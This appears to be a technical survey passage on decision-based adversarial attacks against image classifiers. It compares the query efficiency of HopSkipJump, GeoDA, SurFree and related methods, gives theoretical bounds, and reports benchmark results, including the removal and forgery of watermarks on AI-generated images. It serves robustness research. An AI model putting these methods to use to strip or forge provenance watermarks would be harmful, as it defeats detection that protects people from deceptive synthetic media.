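For d = 150,528, this gives 15r after 1,000 probes, 5r after 10,000 and 1.8r after 100,000. An attacker needs about 79,000 probes to get within a factor of two of the minimum and about 1.1 million to get within 10%.

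When N is well below d, the distance falls as 1/√N, so halving the perturbation takes four times as many queries. When N is well above d, the distance is already close to r, so more queries reduce it only slightly. The excess over r is about r × πd/(4N), which halves each time the number of queries doubles.

These figures vary little from run to run. Rahmati and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the averaged vector that holds for any number of queries. With the probes described here, the bound is about 388/√N for the typical error, plus 2.4/√N to cover 95% of cases. The second term adds less than 1% because the error is a sum over so many dimensions.

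The two formulas imply that, when N is well below d, averaging N labels gives the same distance as knowing the normal's exact components along 2N/π random directions. A thousand labels are therefore equivalent to about 637 exact components, or about 1.6 labels per component.

The model also explains why a substitute network can help so much. If the substitute's normal has a cosine of only 0.1 with the target's, the two are 84 degrees apart, but searching along the substitute's normal still reaches the boundary at 10r. Without the substitute, the attacker would need about 2,400 labels to find an equally good direction.

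### Searching fewer dimensions

If the attacker draws probes from a set of k dimensions, only the errors within that set count, so k replaces d in the formula. The price is that the search can use only the part of the normal that lies in the set. Let ρ be the length of that part, between 0 and 1. The nearest boundary point that the attacker can reach is then r/ρ away, and the crossing distance becomes

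(r/ρ)√(1 + π(k − 1)/(2N)).

Suppose the attacker searches 5,625 dimensions, the number of low-frequency patterns in qFool, and these dimensions contain half the normal's length (ρ = 0.5, chosen only for illustration).

| Probes | All 150,528 dimensions | 5,625 dimensions, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15.4r | 6.3r |
| 10,000 | 5.0r | 2.7r |
| 100,000 | 1.8r | 2.1r |
| 1,000,000 | 1.1r | 2.0r |

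The restricted search is far ahead at first, but it can never get below 2r, and the unrestricted one overtakes it before 100,000 probes.

Restricting the search to a smaller set of patterns helps only if those patterns line up with the classifier's normal better than chance, as low-frequency patterns often do on ordinary image classifiers. A random set of 5,625 dimensions contains only about √(k/d) = 0.19 of the normal's length, and 1,000 probes then give 16.2r, slightly worse than searching all dimensions.

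Some recent attacks choose the dimensions with a neural network. *Latent-HSJA*, which *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) discusses, encodes the image as a much shorter list of numbers, searches over those, and decodes each candidate back into pixels. The formula is only a rough guide here because the decoder is not linear. The method in *Latent Geometric Chords* also minimises the change to the encoded numbers, so a small change to those numbers may be a large ℓ2 change to the image.

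### Curvature and repeated estimates

On a flat boundary, one large batch of probes is better than several small ones, unless the attack combines the small batches. GeoDA uses nearly 6,000 of its 20,000 queries on the last iteration and, in its basic form, discards the earlier estimates. The one-step formula gives it a final perturbation of about 6.4r on a perfectly flat boundary, compared with 3.6r if it used all 20,000 probes at once. HopSkipJump loses less by splitting its queries, because it adds each new estimate to its current direction, and independent errors partly cancel.

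Estimating the normal repeatedly is worthwhile because real boundaries curve. Suppose the closest boundary point is a distance r from the original, and the boundary near it has radius of curvature R and curvature κ = 1/R. If the attack is at a boundary point a small distance s to one side of the closest one, the normal there is tilted by an angle of about s/R. A search from the original along this tilted normal reaches the boundary about rs/R to the side, so each iteration multiplies the sideways error by about r/R, or κr. The excess distance is roughly proportional to the square of the sideways error, so each iteration multiplies it by about (κr)². If R = 2r, each iteration removes about three quarters of the excess, given perfect estimates of the normal.

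This is the idea behind the convergence theorem that Rahmati and colleagues prove for GeoDA. If κr < 1 and the number of queries per iteration is unlimited, the ℓ2 distance converges to the minimum, and each iteration multiplies the excess by roughly a constant factor λ < 1. That minimum may be only a local one, depending on where the search starts. For a limited number of queries, they bound the excess after T iterations by

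λᵀ(r₀ − r) + γ Σ λᵀ⁻ⁱ rᵢ/√Nᵢ,

where r₀ is the starting distance, rᵢ the distance that iteration i would reach with a perfect estimate, and Nᵢ its number of queries. The first term comes from curvature and shrinks with more iterations. The sum comes from noisy estimates and shrinks only with more queries. For probes of unit variance γ is about √d, so even with 6,000 queries in the last iteration, that iteration alone contributes about 5r to the bound. The theorem therefore guarantees little at ordinary query budgets in the full pixel space.

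The bound also shows why a single iteration does badly on a curved boundary, where it leaves an excess of λ(r₀ − r) even with infinitely many queries. When Rahmati and colleagues compared three ways of dividing the same number of queries, a single batch did worst and steadily growing batches did best.

Chen and colleagues prove a weaker form of convergence for HopSkipJump, in which the line from the original image to the current boundary point gradually turns towards the boundary's normal. If the step length is the current distance multiplied by t^(−q), with q strictly between ½ and 1, then 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the line and the normal is at most c·t^(q−1) after t iterations. They give no value for the constant c. The attack need not converge to the boundary point nearest the original image. The proof also assumes that the attacker knows the true gradient, which a decision-based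 attacker has to estimate. The published attack uses q = ½, which is just outside the theorem's range.

The HopSkipJump paper shows that the expected direction of its gradient estimate approaches the true direction as the probes get smaller. The error bound grows with (δd)², where δ is the probe size and d is the number of input dimensions, so HopSkipJump makes δ proportional to 1/d. This bound covers systematic error, but not the random error from using only a few hundred probes. Another theorem in the paper shows that subtracting the average label reduces the random error once the labels are uneven enough. With 100 probes, that means a split more uneven than roughly 55 to 45.

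In Chen and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet, HopSkipJump had still not converged after 25,000 queries. This is expected under the one-step model, which puts the distance at 3.2r at that point. Chen and colleagues suspected that the number of queries needed depends on the image's dimensions and the smoothness of the boundary.

Maho and colleagues show that on a flat boundary SurFree, which does not estimate the normal, reaches the minimal perturbation after searching every perpendicular direction once. A colour photograph has 150,527 such directions. On a smooth convex boundary, searching them repeatedly leads to a local minimum. They cite a result that this kind of search converges, on average, about as fast as gradient descent does in the worst case, and each step needs far fewer queries than estimating a gradient.

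Maho and colleagues found that SurFree outperformed HopSkipJump and GeoDA when only a few hundred queries were available. The flat model predicts that averaging should win instead, even at small budgets, because an exact component of the normal is only as useful as about 1.6 labels and SurFree uses more queries than that on each direction. The model must be missing something that matters early in the search, possibly SurFree's choice of image patterns.

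Despite these gaps, attackers and researchers rely on the boundary being nearly flat close to an image. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (2026) tested old and new watermark detectors with CGBA, chosen as the most efficient black-box attack on locally linear classifiers. All the guarantees above also assume the classifier always gives the same answer to the same image.

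### Lower bounds for any attacker

The results so far concern particular algorithms, and a better algorithm might need fewer queries. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, looked for a minimum that applies to every attacker. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task and the learning algorithm, but not the training data or any random choices made during training. It can query the classifier at most q times, and must then produce a rule for perturbing every possible input by at most ε without further access to the classifier. The query complexity is the smallest q that allows some attacker to cause at least half the errors that a white-box attacker could cause with the same ε. The attacker must succeed with probability 0.99 over the choice of training data.

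The lower bound comes from counting. With q yes-or-no answers, an attacker can end up with at most 2^q different perturbation rules. Suppose any one rule works against at most a share p of the classifiers that training could have produced. All 2^q rules together then work against at most a share 2^q × p, so

q ≥ log₂(0.99/p).

If each rule works against one classifier in a million, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. The more the decision boundary could vary from one training run to the next, the smaller that fraction is and the higher the minimum number of queries. Głuch and Urbanke call this variation the entropy of the decision boundary.

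They applied the bound to two artificial tasks. In one, the data lie on two parallel line segments of length m, one for each label, and the classifier gives each point the label of its nearest training example. With 2m training examples, an attacker needs on the order of m queries to cause nearly all the achievable errors. Each stretch of the boundary between the segments depends on the examples near it, so learning one stretch reveals almost nothing about the rest. If the classifier instead separates the segments with a straight line, the attacker can find the whole line by locating two points on it with two binary searches, regardless of the number of training examples.

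The other task is telling apart two concentric spheres in d dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier is a quadratic network, a small neural network that squares its intermediate values, and its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. Głuch and Urbanke argue that an attack needs at least order d queries. They prove this only for a simplified model in which all the errors lie in one randomly oriented cap of the sphere, and conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack. An ellipsoid has about d² parameters, so they expect about d² queries to be enough for an attack.

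A further theorem links the bound to accuracy. Suppose a classifier has an ordinary error rate of δ, and perturbations of size ε can raise it to η. The query complexity is then at least log₂(η/(3Cδ)), where Cδ is the highest probability, over all points near the data, that training produces a classifier that gets the point wrong. Głuch and Urbanke cite a quadratic network for 500-dimensional spheres with an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, which perturbations of size 0.18 raise to one half. Even at this accuracy, with C = 1, the theorem guarantees only that an attacker needs at least 64 queries, far fewer than the thousands used in ordinary attacks.

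These bounds do not carry over directly to deployed image classifiers. Nobody has calculated p for a large network trained on photographs, and bounds "of order d" leave out constants that matter when a service has to choose a limit. The definition also concerns an attacker who must learn enough to perturb all inputs, whereas the attacks in the previous section target one image at a time. In the nearest-neighbour example, attacking a single point requires finding only the nearby stretch of boundary, and the number of queries this takes does not grow with m. A classifier can therefore have a high query complexity in this sense even if an attacker needs few queries to fool it on any particular image.

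### The same problem in watermarking

With some watermark detectors, an attacker who learns the decision boundary near one image learns it for all images. Watermarking researchers studied attacks of this kind from 1997 onwards, calling them "oracle attacks" and "sensitivity attacks". They considered detectors that an attacker could query freely, such as one built into a media player to enforce copyright. *Fraternal Twins* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2017) later compared this work with research on adversarial examples and found that researchers in both fields were looking for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary.

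The simplest detector in this literature is linear. The owner adds a secret pattern w to an image x to get x + w. To test an image y, the detector multiplies each value of y by the corresponding value of w, adds up the products, and reports a watermark if the total y·w exceeds a threshold η. The boundary y·w = η is flat, and its normal points along w. An attacker who finds the normal on one image can therefore remove the watermark from every image that carries it and add it to images that don't.

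The two-dimensional example in the previous section, with the boundary 3a + 4b = 12, shows how queries expose such a pattern. A search from the origin meets the boundary at 4 along the first axis and at 3 along the second. The reciprocals of these distances, 1/4 and 1/3, are in the ratio 3 to 4, the same as the hidden weights. Quiring and colleagues note that in d dimensions the attacker can recover a linear watermark from a number of boundary points proportional to d. *New sensitivity analysis attack* (2005) presented a method for detectors like this one that needs no repeated rounds of estimation and takes at most n + 1 steps for a signal of n values.

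Finding each boundary point takes a binary search, so the total number of queries is the number of points multiplied by the number of search steps. With 20 steps per point, a colour photograph of 150,528 values would take about 3 million queries. Approximating the pattern takes far fewer. By the formula for signed probes, d queries (about 150,000) give a direction with a cosine of 0.62 to the true one, and a perturbation in that estimated direction crosses the boundary at 1.6r.

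For this detector r is small. If the original image is uncorrelated with w, and the threshold is halfway between the values expected for unmarked and marked images, the boundary is half the length of w away. The rough copy therefore removes the watermark with a perturbation of about 0.8 times the length of w, which is smaller than the change the owner made by adding it. The attacker also needs the 150,000 queries only once. For every later image with the same pattern, the attacker already has the direction and needs only a few queries to find the right distance. Limiting the queries per image would do little to stop this, because the attacker can spread the estimation over many images.

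In *Joint Detection-Estimation Games for Sensitivity Analysis Attacks*, El Choubassi and Moulin looked for a limit on how well any such attacker can do. Each boundary search gives a slightly noisy measurement of the pattern. With ρ measurements for each value of w, the variance of the attacker's error is at least about 1/(ρJ), where J is the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much information one measurement gives about an unknown quantity. The owner wants both a low J and a reliable detector, but these aims conflict.

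In El Choubassi and Moulin's example, a detector that matches the true statistics of image data makes the fewest mistakes but has a J of 3,183. Deliberately assuming somewhat different statistics lowers J to 1,204 and reduces the rate at which errors fall with signal size by less than 1%. A larger mismatch lowers J to 412 and reduces that rate by about 6%. For the same accuracy, the attacker would need 2.6 and 7.7 times as many measurements, respectively. The owner gives up little detection performance, but the number of measurements the attacker needs grows only by a constant factor, and El Choubassi and Moulin note that enough measurements still reveal the pattern precisely.

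### The Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack and HopSkipJump

Later watermark detectors had curved boundaries, partly to resist these attacks. *The blind Newton sensitivity attack* (Comesaña, Pérez-Freire and Pérez-González, 2006) introduced a method that needs only the detector's yes-or-no answers and can both remove and forge watermarks. As Quiring and colleagues describe it, the attack starts from a boundary point found in a random direction. It changes one coordinate slightly, finds the boundary again by binary search, and records how much the distance to the original has changed. Repeating this for every coordinate shows how the distance varies in all directions, so the attack can move to a closer boundary point.

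The attack minimises the distance to the boundary in a given direction, the same quantity that OPT minimised on neural networks twelve years later. On a flat boundary, it finds the minimal perturbation in a single iteration. It is also guaranteed to reach the optimum on convex boundaries, and researchers used it successfully on detectors with polynomial and even fractal boundaries.

HopSkipJump follows the same cycle but estimates the boundary's normal differently. The Blind Newton attack measures each coordinate precisely, using perhaps 20 queries for each. A HopSkipJump probe changes all the coordinates at once and uses one query. With 10,000 queries, Blind Newton would measure only 500 of a photograph's 150,528 coordinates. If the normal is spread evenly over the pixels, those 500 give a direction that crosses a flat boundary at about 17r, compared with 5r for 10,000 signed HopSkipJump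 probes. Blind Newton does worse because it uses most of its queries to add precision to a few coordinates and leaves the rest unknown.

The advantage reverses at very large query budgets. After 3 million queries, the Blind Newton attack has measured every coordinate and, on a flat boundary, has essentially found the minimum perturbation. The same number of signed probes leaves the perturbation about 4% larger than the minimum. Few attackers would care about that 4%, but an accurate estimate of the boundary's normal is more valuable when the normal is also the secret pattern for a whole collection of images.

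*Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (2026) treats today's adversarial attacks on neural watermark decoders as successors to these sensitivity attacks. It also separates them from the wider problem of watermark security, which includes whether an outsider can read, write or erase the hidden bits. For the linear detector, crossing the boundary and learning the secret amount to the same thing, but the normal of a neural decoder's boundary can change from image to image. A direction estimated on one image may therefore not work on the next, and the attacker may have to repeat the queries.

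## Measurements on ordinary image classifiers

HopSkipJump is still the usual baseline for new decision-based attacks, so the curves that Chen and colleagues measured in 2019 serve as the historical reference. They ran it beside the Boundary Attack and OPT on several image collections, including CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 colour images in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). The CIFAR-10 test used 1,000 images and a 20-layer ResNet, a common design of convolutional network, which passes small filters across the picture. The ImageNet test used only 100 images from ten classes, scaled to 224 × 224 pixels, and a 50-layer ResNet. The networks classified all these images correctly before the attack. The median ℓ2 distances for untargeted attacks were:

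| Images and network | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| | OPT | 2.07 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| | OPT | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

On ImageNet, HopSkipJump got closer to the original with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000.

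Dividing a distance by √d gives the typical change to one pixel value, so the two datasets can be compared. After 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump's typical change was about 6.4 of the 255 levels on ImageNet and 2.6 on CIFAR-10. After 20,000, it was about 0.6 on both. The attack therefore needed more queries on the larger ImageNet images to reach the same small change. Rounding in an ordinary image file would remove much of a 0.6-level change, so the last part of the curve matters mainly in experiments that allow fractional pixel values.

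### A thousand queries or fewer

Maho and colleagues compared four attacks at small budgets on 350 ImageNet images and an 18-layer ResNet. They counted the share of images that each attack brought within an ℓ2 distance of 10:

| Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 2,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 13% | 23% | 40% |
| GeoDA | 25% | 52% | 70% |
| QEBA | 32% | 46% | 69% |
| SurFree | 44% | 57% | 73% |

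SurFree's lead was largest at 500 queries and had nearly disappeared by 2,000. By about 3,750 queries, QEBA, which follows HopSkipJump's cycle but draws its probes from low-frequency patterns, was ahead. At 10,000 queries, the mean distances were 2.09 for QEBA, 2.72 for SurFree, 3.48 for a version of HopSkipJump with smaller batches of probes, and 4.63 for GeoDA.

ADBA needs even fewer queries, though by a different measure. Wang and colleagues allowed an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.05, or about 13 levels, and attacked 1,000 ImageNet images on each of six networks. With 1,000 queries, both versions of ADBA fooled the networks on about 90% of the images. RayS fooled them on about 80%, and HopSkipJump, OPT and Sign-OPT on less than 30%. The median number of queries for the refined version, ADBA-md, ranged from 115 on VGG-19, an older convolutional network, to 273 on ResNet-50.

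These results do not show that ADBA is better than SurFree. ADBA is allowed to change all 150,528 values by 0.05, which gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 19.4. SurFree's mean ℓ2 distance after 1,000 queries was 10.2, on a different network. Each attack does well by the norm it was designed for, and neither paper tested both attacks.

The other way to save queries is to get information from a source other than the target network. SQBA, an attack from 2024, combines HopSkipJump's estimate with gradients from a substitute network. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested both attacks on a Vision Transformer (ViT), a network that cuts the image into patches and compares them with one another. After 1,000 queries, the mean ℓ2 distance was 37.8 for HopSkipJump and 12.9 for SQBA with a well-chosen substitute.

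### Common conditions and the newest results

Zheng and colleagues built BlackboxBench because papers in this field test on different networks and images, which makes progress hard to judge. It runs 13 decision-based attacks in one framework. The main ImageNet test uses a ResNet-50 and 1,000 images, one from each class. An attack succeeds if its perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of at most 3 or an ℓ∞ norm of at most 0.03, and an untargeted attack may use up to 10,000 queries.

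Under these conditions, success rates and query efficiency improved from the attacks of 2017 to those of 2022. CISA, which also uses a substitute network, had the highest success rate and the lowest average number of queries for both norms and both goals. In Zheng and colleagues' plot of perturbation size against queries for untargeted ℓ∞ attacks, CISA's perturbations shrank fastest at the start. QEBA and two similar attacks also did well, but OPT and Sign-OPT still had large perturbations after many queries.

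Sign-OPT's poor results seem to depend on the norm. In the ℓ2 tests by Ma and colleagues, it reached a smaller mean distance than HopSkipJump on ViT after 10,000 queries (4.57 against 5.64).

The newest detailed curves come from Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*. Their attack, ARS-OPT, adds momentum to Sign-OPT. It keeps a running record of past updates and estimates the slope slightly ahead of the current direction. ARS-OPT-S restricts the probes to 9,408 dimensions, and PARS-OPT adds directions computed on substitute networks. The table shows mean ℓ2 distances for untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, a convolutional network that takes 299 × 299 pixel images, measured over 1,000 ImageNet images.

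| Attack | 2,000 queries | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump (2019) | 44.53 | 26.31 | 17.92 | 11.65 |
| GeoDA (2020) | 20.12 | 14.33 | 12.49 | 9.69 |
| SurFree (2020) | 38.48 | 26.35 | 20.17 | 13.82 |
| QEBA (2020) | 16.54 | 8.08 | 5.82 | 3.66 |
| ARS-OPT (2025) | 46.60 | 24.24 | 15.74 | 9.30 |
| ARS-OPT-S (2025) | 25.02 | 10.38 | 6.46 | 3.92 |
| PARS-OPT, two substitutes (2025) | 9.91 | 4.41 | 3.62 | 3.05 |

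PARS-OPT reached a smaller distance with 4,000 queries than HopSkipJump did with 10,000. But QEBA, then five years old, beat both versions of ARS-OPT at every budget. On this network, the improvement since 2020 came from the substitutes, not from a better search. The search improved on Swin, a newer transformer, where ARS-OPT-S reached a distance of 3.99 after 10,000 queries, compared with 7.02 for QEBA.

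A substitute helps only if it resembles the target. Ma and colleagues tested this with Prior-OPT, which measures how well each substitute's direction works on the target and weights it accordingly. With ResNet-101 as the target, one convolutional substitute cut the mean distance after 10,000 queries from 4.75 to 2.16. With Swin as the target, a ResNet-50 substitute cut it only from 9.90 to 9.63. Adding a transformer called ConViT reduced it to 4.90, and three more substitutes reduced it to 2.58.

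Using a substitute network requires no queries to the target, but substitutes were unusually easy to find in these experiments because anyone can download networks trained on ImageNet's images and classes. An attacker facing a private classifier may not have a substitute as similar to the target.

New hard-label attacks appeared in 2026, including those in *GuidedRay* and *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, so the 2025 figures may not remain the lowest.

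### Comparing the curve with the prediction

In the flat-boundary model of the previous section, halving the distance takes four times as many queries while the query budget is small. Ma and colleagues derive a matching result for Sign-OPT. They show that with q probes, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients averages (2(q − 1)/π + 1)/d.

HopSkipJump's measured curve is steeper than the model predicts. The table compares how many times smaller the median distance became with the model's prediction, counting every query as a probe:

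| | 1,000 to 5,000: predicted | measured | 5,000 to 20,000: predicted | measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet | 2.2 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 |

The model predicts the general shape correctly. Both curves fall most steeply at first, and the CIFAR-10 curve flattens sooner, as expected with 3,072 dimensions instead of 150,528. But the model underestimates the fall everywhere. It describes a single batch of probes, whereas HopSkipJump builds on many batches. Much of the early fall probably also comes from leaving a poor starting point, which the model does not include.

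GeoDA is a fairer test of the model because it does not combine its batches. On Inception-v4, the model predicts that GeoDA's distance should shrink by a factor of 1.41 between 2,000 and 4,000 queries and by a factor of 2.2 between 2,000 and 10,000. The measured factors were 1.40 and 2.1. HopSkipJump starts with a much larger distance than GeoDA but catches up, because its distance shrank by a factor of 3.8 over the longer range. On Swin, HopSkipJump already had the smaller distance at 4,000 queries, and at 10,000 its distance was 10.6, compared with 19.1 for GeoDA.

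It is harder to tell how close the curves get to the minimal perturbation. Chen and colleagues cite white-box results only for targeted attacks. On ImageNet, the Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard gradient-based method, averaged an ℓ2 distance of 0.96, while targeted HopSkipJump had a median of 10.95 after 20,000 queries, more than eleven times as large. On CIFAR-10, the white-box average was 0.33 and HopSkipJump's median was lower, at 0.21, so either the white-box attack missed the minimum or a few difficult images pulled up its average.

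Chen and colleagues note that untargeted HopSkipJump attacks matched the white-box figure of 0.96 with 10,000 to 15,000 queries. This comparison favors HopSkipJump, because causing any wrong label never takes a larger perturbation than causing a particular one. Its perturbation size was still falling at 20,000 queries, which suggests that 0.84 was not the minimum.

In the 2025 results, the smallest mean perturbation that any attack reached on Inception-v4 was 3.05, so the mean minimal perturbation is at most 3.05. HopSkipJump's mean after 10,000 queries was therefore at least 3.8 times the mean minimal perturbation. PARS-OPT's curve had nearly levelled off by then, but it may have stalled above the minimum, and there is no white-box result on the same images to check against.

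### What moves the curve

On ImageNet, a targeted attack is much harder than an untargeted one. HopSkipJump's median perturbation after 20,000 queries was 10.95 for targeted attacks and 0.84 for untargeted ones, a factor of 13. On CIFAR-10 the factor was 1.6. ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes, so a randomly chosen target class is likely to be further from the original image. BlackboxBench allows targeted attacks 100,000 queries because with 10,000 most attack methods would not succeed even once.

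Targeted attacks also stall more easily. On Inception-v4, Xu and colleagues found that Prior-OPT with two substitutes reached a mean distance of 42.6 after 2,000 queries, compared with 59.2 for ARS-OPT-S. By 20,000 queries, Prior-OPT had almost stopped improving at 18.0, while ARS-OPT-S had reached 7.4. Someone who saw only Prior-OPT's curve could have concluded that the boundary was about 18 away.

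How researchers pick the target class also matters. Chen and colleagues chose it at random, Zheng and colleagues took the class with the middle score, and Xu and colleagues took the next class in ImageNet's numbering. Classes with neighbouring numbers are often similar, such as two breeds of dog, which may make Xu and colleagues' targets easier to reach.

**Image resolution.** More pixels mean more directions to search, which raises the number of queries. They also allow a larger ℓ2 perturbation under the same ℓ∞ limit. A change of 0.03 to every value has an ℓ2 norm of 1.7 in a 32 × 32 colour image and 11.6 in a 224 × 224 one. When Zheng and colleagues resized ImageNet pictures to widths between 32 and 400 pixels, attacks with a fixed ℓ∞ limit succeeded less often on the small ones. In slices through the decision boundary, the boundary was further from a 64-pixel image than from a 224-pixel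 one. Part of the effect may come from testing the networks on image sizes they weren't trained on.

**Architecture.** Chen and colleagues saw little difference between a ResNet and a DenseNet, another convolutional design, trained on the same images. In BlackboxBench, which covers a wider range of architectures, Zheng and colleagues divided the average number of queries by the success rate and found that a ViT and ConvNeXt-T, a recent convolutional network, were generally harder to attack than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. In two-dimensional slices of the input space, the networks that were harder to attack had large unbroken regions for each label, while the easier ones had fragmented regions with many boundaries close to the image.

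Transformers are not all harder to attack than convolutional networks. Ma and colleagues ran Sign-OPT against four networks that all take 224 × 224 images. After 10,000 queries, the mean ℓ2 distances were 4.57 for a ViT, 4.75 for ResNet-101, 7.19 for GC ViT (another transformer) and 9.90 for Swin. The ViT was no harder to attack than the convolutional ResNet-101, and Swin's distance was more than twice the ViT's. These distances can exceed the smallest perturbation that would work, because the attack may not find it. With five substitute models, the distance fell to 1.61 on ResNet-101 and 2.58 on Swin, so much of Swin's apparent advantage came from how hard its decision boundary was to search.

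Adversarial training teaches a network to label adversarial examples correctly, which pushes the decision boundary outwards. Chen and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. On an ordinary network, HopSkipJump's median ℓ∞ distance was 0.136 after 20,000 queries. On an adversarially trained network, it found adversarial examples within a distance of 0.3 for only 11% of images, even after 50,000 queries. A white-box attack succeeded on 7.4%, so a lack of information about the network does not explain the low success rate.

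BlackboxBench shows the same pattern on ImageNet. Adversarial training sharply reduced the success rates of targeted ℓ∞ attacks, but the attacks used about as many queries as they did on an ordinary ResNet-50. This is consistent with a decision boundary that is further away but no harder to search. The two best decision-based attacks still succeeded on more than 70% of images with up to 100,000 queries. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered test images, from 76% for the ordinary ResNet-50 to between 43% and 63% for the three adversarially trained versions.

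### Averages, thresholds and baselines

The median distance is informative for a service that wants to protect typical images, but it doesn't show how badly an attack does on the hardest ones. Chen and colleagues' median of 0.84 would be the same whether the worst 49 of their 100 images had distances of 1 or 50. Zheng and colleagues found some images on which every attack failed or needed a very large number of queries, and their slices showed these images lying far from any boundary.

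Mean distances include the hard images, but they can rank attacks differently from success rates. Xu and colleagues attacked CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and counted an attack as successful if the ℓ2 distance was below √(0.001d), or 12.3 for a 224 × 224 image. After 4,000 queries with two substitutes, PARS-OPT had a smaller mean distance than Prior-OPT (12.25 against 12.66) but a slightly lower success rate (65.1% against 65.6%). After 10,000 queries, PARS-OPT's mean distance had fallen to 8.4, but 21% of the images were still above the threshold.

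The choice of perturbation limit can hide most of the difference between attacks. Zheng and colleagues varied the ℓ∞ limit for score-based attacks from 1 to 32 levels. At 1 level no attack succeeded on more than 31% of images, and at 32 levels all but one succeeded on every image, so only the limits in between distinguish good attacks from poor ones.

The choice of test images seems to matter less. Zheng and colleagues drew five different sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, each with one image per class, and the ranking of the attacks stayed the same. But results for single images varied widely, so the HopSkipJump baseline, measured on 100 images from ten classes, is more subject to chance.

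A more serious problem is that researchers usually run competing attacks themselves. Chen and colleagues reported a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.017 for HopSkipJump on ResNet-50 after 5,000 queries, so at least half of the images were well within 0.05. Wang and colleagues gave HopSkipJump 10,000 queries on a ResNet-50 and reported that it got within 0.05 on only 12.7% of images. They used newer weights for the network, which may explain some of the gap, as may the attack's settings. Whatever the cause, using that baseline makes ADBA's advantage over HopSkipJump look larger than it probably would against the original measurements. RayS, which succeeded on 98.8% of images in the same test, is the more useful comparison.

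SurFree's results also differ between tests. It beat GeoDA and QEBA at 2,000 queries in Maho and colleagues' test, but in Xu and colleagues' test its mean distance was about twice that of GeoDA and QEBA. Xu and colleagues list SurFree as searching without dimension reduction, although its published settings restrict the search to half of the block patterns, so the two tests may have used different versions of the attack.

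The HopSkipJump, GeoDA and SurFree figures for Inception-v4 in Xu and colleagues' paper match those in Ma and colleagues' paper to the second decimal place. The two papers share four authors, and separate runs of a random search would be unlikely to match so closely, so the figures almost certainly come from the same runs and count as one measurement.

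## Measurements on detectors of AI-generated images, with and without watermarks

With more queries, an attacker can reliably fool an ordinary image classifier using a smaller perturbation. The same is true for passive detectors of AI-generated images, but results for watermark detectors vary widely. One fails to detect its watermark after a few dozen queries and a faint change to the image, while evading another still requires visible damage to the image even with the largest number of queries in the published tests. Forging a watermark is usually much harder than removing one.

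### Two kinds of detector under the same attacks

Guo and colleagues made the most direct comparison, in the ImageDetectBench benchmark. They paired four collections of ordinary images with four image generators and used the captions of the ordinary images as prompts, so that the generated images would have similar content. Each pair supplied 20,000 images for training the passive detectors and 2,000 for testing, half of them generated.

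Three of the passive detectors came from published research. UnivCLIP and DE-FAKE classify images using CLIP features, and DE-FAKE also uses a caption, which another network writes if the image has none. FreqDetect uses only an image's DCT coefficients. Without an attack, UnivCLIP correctly classified an average of 95.8% of images, DE-FAKE 96.5% and FreqDetect 81.5%. An attacker doesn't need to perturb an image that the detector already misclassifies.

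The watermark detectors made almost no errors without an attack. Guo and colleagues ran the query attacks on three of them: 32-bit StegaStamp, a smoothed version of StegaStamp, and Stable Signature, a 48-bit watermark that Meta built into the image generator. The smoothed version uses the same decoder but adds random noise to 100 copies of the image, counts the wrong bits in each copy and compares the median count with the threshold. Guo and colleagues left out a fourth watermark, Tree-Ring, because checking one image takes 2.17 seconds and 10,000 queries would take six hours.

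For removal, HopSkipJump started from a JPEG-compressed copy of the generated image that the detector no longer flagged. For forgery, it started from a watermarked image, because ordinary edits cannot produce a false watermark. The attack has an image that fools the detector at every step, so Guo and colleagues plotted the LPIPS score between the original and final images against the query budget. HopSkipJump minimises a pixel norm, not LPIPS, so a small rise in the curve doesn't necessarily mean that the perturbation grew in that norm.

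HopSkipJump fooled DE-FAKE, the most robust of the passive detectors, into classifying generated images as real and real images as generated. LPIPS scores were low in both cases, and the published examples show no obvious loss of quality. Against StegaStamp and Stable Signature, the attack could remove the watermark and keep acceptable image quality, but only with a high query budget. Against smoothed StegaStamp, the LPIPS score for removal stayed high. Forging a watermark obviously damaged the images for all three watermark detectors.

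These removal curves start from different points. Under heavy JPEG compression (quality 20), smoothed StegaStamp classified 99% of test images correctly, compared with 72% for Stable Signature. Half of the test images carried no watermark and caused almost no false alarms, so Stable Signature must have missed about 56% of the watermarked ones. HopSkipJump can therefore often start from a less damaged image when attacking Stable Signature than when attacking smoothed StegaStamp.

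Guo and colleagues also ran Square Attack with up to 10,000 queries per image and a range of ℓ∞ limits. Against watermark detectors, the attack used bit accuracy as its score. DE-FAKE missed more than 20% of the attacked images, compared with 1% to 5% without an attack, and its false alarms rose quickly as the limit grew. StegaStamp and Stable Signature missed slightly more images than without an attack, smoothed StegaStamp missed few, and forgery almost never succeeded against any of these three watermark detectors.

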